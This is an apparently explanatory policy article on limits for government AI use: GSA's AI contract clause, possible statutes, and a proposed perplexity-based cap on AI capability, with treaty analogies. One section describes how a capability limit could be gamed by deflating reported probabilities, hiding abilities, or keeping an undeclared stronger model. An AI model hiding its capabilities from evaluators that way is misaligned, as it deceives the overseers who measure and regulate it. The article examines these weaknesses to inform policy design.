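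There is a good case for the override, because an agency's rights shouldn't depend on which terms a junior employee clicked to accept. It also protects small agencies that lack the bargaining power to negotiate with a large AI company. But neither reason requires the government to ignore every supplier's limits. GSA could have let suppliers list a few exclusions before signing, as Anthropic tried to do.

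### Inspection in one direction

The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens safety guardrails. They must also give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

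The clause would also produce evidence about how officials use AI. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that a system that reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent must provide a summary of the steps it records, including through an audit trail. An inspector could use that trail to see which databases a model had searched for an official. But the clause gives the trail to the government and gives the supplier no right to check whether officials have stayed within the order's purposes.

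The supplier may even have trouble using its own records. The final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test for deciding which data deserves protection. Protecting these records makes sense for security, because a sudden rise in questions about one country could reveal an operation. But Microsoft relied on its own business records when it investigated the Israeli army's use of Azure. A supplier that searched its usage records for signs of a breach might now be accused of misusing protected data.

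An independent board or court can interpret a GSA contract when the parties disagree. The contracting officer decides the dispute first, but under the Contract Disputes Act the company can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. This process works well for a supplier that disagrees about a payment or a suspension, but it helps much less with misuse that the supplier cannot see.

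### The argument over ideology

Most of the public argument was about a different limit, on what the models may output. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In its March draft, GSA asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems neutral and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. In June it dropped the example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. In the final clause, it asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

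Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text would do much less harm, but warned that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group EFF objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because the phrase could mean very different things to different people.

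McSherry's objection is the strongest of these. The government chooses the tests, and under the June draft it had to disclose them only when it relied on them to penalise a supplier. A contractor can't check in advance whether its model complies, because the term is undefined and the contractor hasn't seen the tests. GSA did cap a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system at 25 percent of the order's value.

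Industry views were mixed. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in June but asked for a clearer scope and a phased timetable (PSC 2026, published in August). Palantir, a data analysis company with many government customers, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but thought parts could still keep technology companies out of government work.

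### What a statute would change

GSA wrote its clause for GSA contracts, and contracts the Defense Department negotiates itself can use other terms. A statute could cover both kinds of contract, as well as software an agency writes itself and free models it runs on its own servers with no supplier to object.

A new statute can narrow every contract for "any lawful use" at once. Suppose Congress barred federal agencies from analysing location data on people in the United States without a warrant, even data they had bought. If "lawful" is a moving reference, these contracts would permit less from the day the law took effect, and no company would have to renegotiate. With a fixed reference, agencies would still have to stop the analysis, but if one continued, its supplier couldn't treat the violation of the new law as a breach of contract.

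Congress could later repeal the limit, so a supplier that wants it to last still needs its own exclusion. But a statute takes the decision away from the department, which can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking anyone outside the executive branch.

A statute's effect depends heavily on which agencies and acts it covers. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain customer records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, which would have closed much of the gap in the law on purchased data. But a military office that protects bases might have argued that it was neither kind of agency, and the bill regulated buying records, not how a model could be used on them afterwards.

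Congress can also adopt language that sounds like a limit but forbids very little. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement guides officials and gives critics something to cite, but it is much weaker than a rule that the department "shall not" connect an AI system to a launch decision, with a named official who must certify compliance each year.

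Exceptions need the same care. Lawmakers often let a secretary waive a restriction when national security requires it, which is reasonable because no legislature can foresee every emergency. But if the secretary alone decides whether that condition is met, the waiver works like a self-judging clause. Congress could reduce this danger by making each waiver expire after, say, 30 days and requiring a report on the specific system and operation it covers.

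People affected by secret surveillance would still have difficulty getting a court to hear their case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. A statute that limits surveillance by AI therefore needs an inspector who can read the logs without waiting for a lawsuit, and GSA's audit trail would be a good place to start.

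### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would restrict what a model can do regardless of who uses it or why, so they do not define permitted use. They are, however, meant to address the biggest problem with permitted-use definitions by giving outsiders something to measure.

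The suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the passage has *N* tokens and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the one that actually came in position *i*, then:

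$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which have a product of 1/64 and a perplexity of about 2.8. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity, and a company could not go below it without showing its safeguards.

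Perplexity is useful for verification because calculating it takes no judgment about anyone's motives, and two inspectors with the same model and the same text should get the same number. Inspectors comparing different models would first have to agree on units, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model gives a word a probability of 1/16 as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another splits the word in two and gives each half 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although both models assign the word the same overall probability. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token removes this difference.

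### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score.

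A company could game a perplexity limit by halving every probability its model reports and spreading the other half thinly over thousands of nonsense tokens. This exactly doubles the perplexity, but the likeliest token at each step stays the same, so a model that always writes the likeliest token gives the same answers as before. Ordinary benchmarks give companies a reason to make a model look better than it is, but a limit gives them a reason to make it look worse by hiding its abilities, which is much easier than faking them.

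Inspectors could catch a crude trick like this by examining the model directly, but training could produce a similar effect that is harder to detect. Inspectors would also need to know about every model the company has. A company could submit one model for measurement and keep a stronger one for internal use, just as a country could run a nuclear plant it hasn't declared.

The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious, because it applies even if every company is honest. Reinforcement learning trains a model through practice, which can make it much better at writing software or planning a long task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit would have good reason to focus on this kind of training, and its models could become much more capable while their measured perplexity barely changed.

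Comparing human and machine perplexity is also a poor way to measure how far a machine exceeds people at anything else. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that was far worse than people at most jobs. A limit would therefore have to rest on a separate study linking perplexity scores to abilities that matter. OpenAI could reply that an imperfect number reported by every company is still better than no common number, and Kaplan's offer to collaborate suggests some sympathy with that view.

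None of this would settle whether a particular use is harmful. The office that wants to rank residents near military bases by risk doesn't need a superhuman model, while a hospital might want the strongest one available to plan a difficult treatment. A numerical limit suits uranium enrichment better because the percentage is closely tied to what the material can do, whereas perplexity has no such link to surveillance or weapons. A limit on perplexity could slow the arrival of dangerous abilities, but it couldn't replace a rule about how governments use the abilities that models already have.

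### Revising and leaving an agreement

A numerical limit on AI needs a way to change, because advances in the technology will make almost any number outdated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would cap the number of calculations used to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips to verify compliance. They acknowledge that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective. If better methods tripled the ability gained from each calculation every year, then after two years a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that would have needed nine times as many calculations at the start.

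Existing law offers several ways to handle this. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that threshold without a new act, although the European Parliament and the Council can object. A company can also argue that its model doesn't present the risks the presumption is meant to capture. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the result binds those who voted against it. That is much faster than a treaty amendment that each state has to ratify, but a government that fears falling behind in AI would probably find it hard to accept limits it had voted against.

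GSA's clause is the easiest to revise because it is a class deviation, so the agency could restore "any lawful Government purpose" with another memo. Imposing the change on a company in the middle of a contract would be harder, since Koses's memo requires "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return, for adding new terms to an existing contract. That requirement may do little to protect a company whose main alternative is to lose its place on a standing contract.

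Exit terms matter just as much. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the state judges for itself whether it may leave. North Korea used this clause in 2003 and tested a nuclear device three years later. Three months could be a long time in AI, because a state that already had the chips and training methods might need only to start a training run it had prepared. A longer notice period would help only if inspectors kept their access until it ended. The US-India nuclear agreement keeps inspections in place even after the agreement ends, which is possible because inspectors can still count the uranium. A model's weights, however, are a file that a government can copy after it leaves an agreement and before inspectors return.
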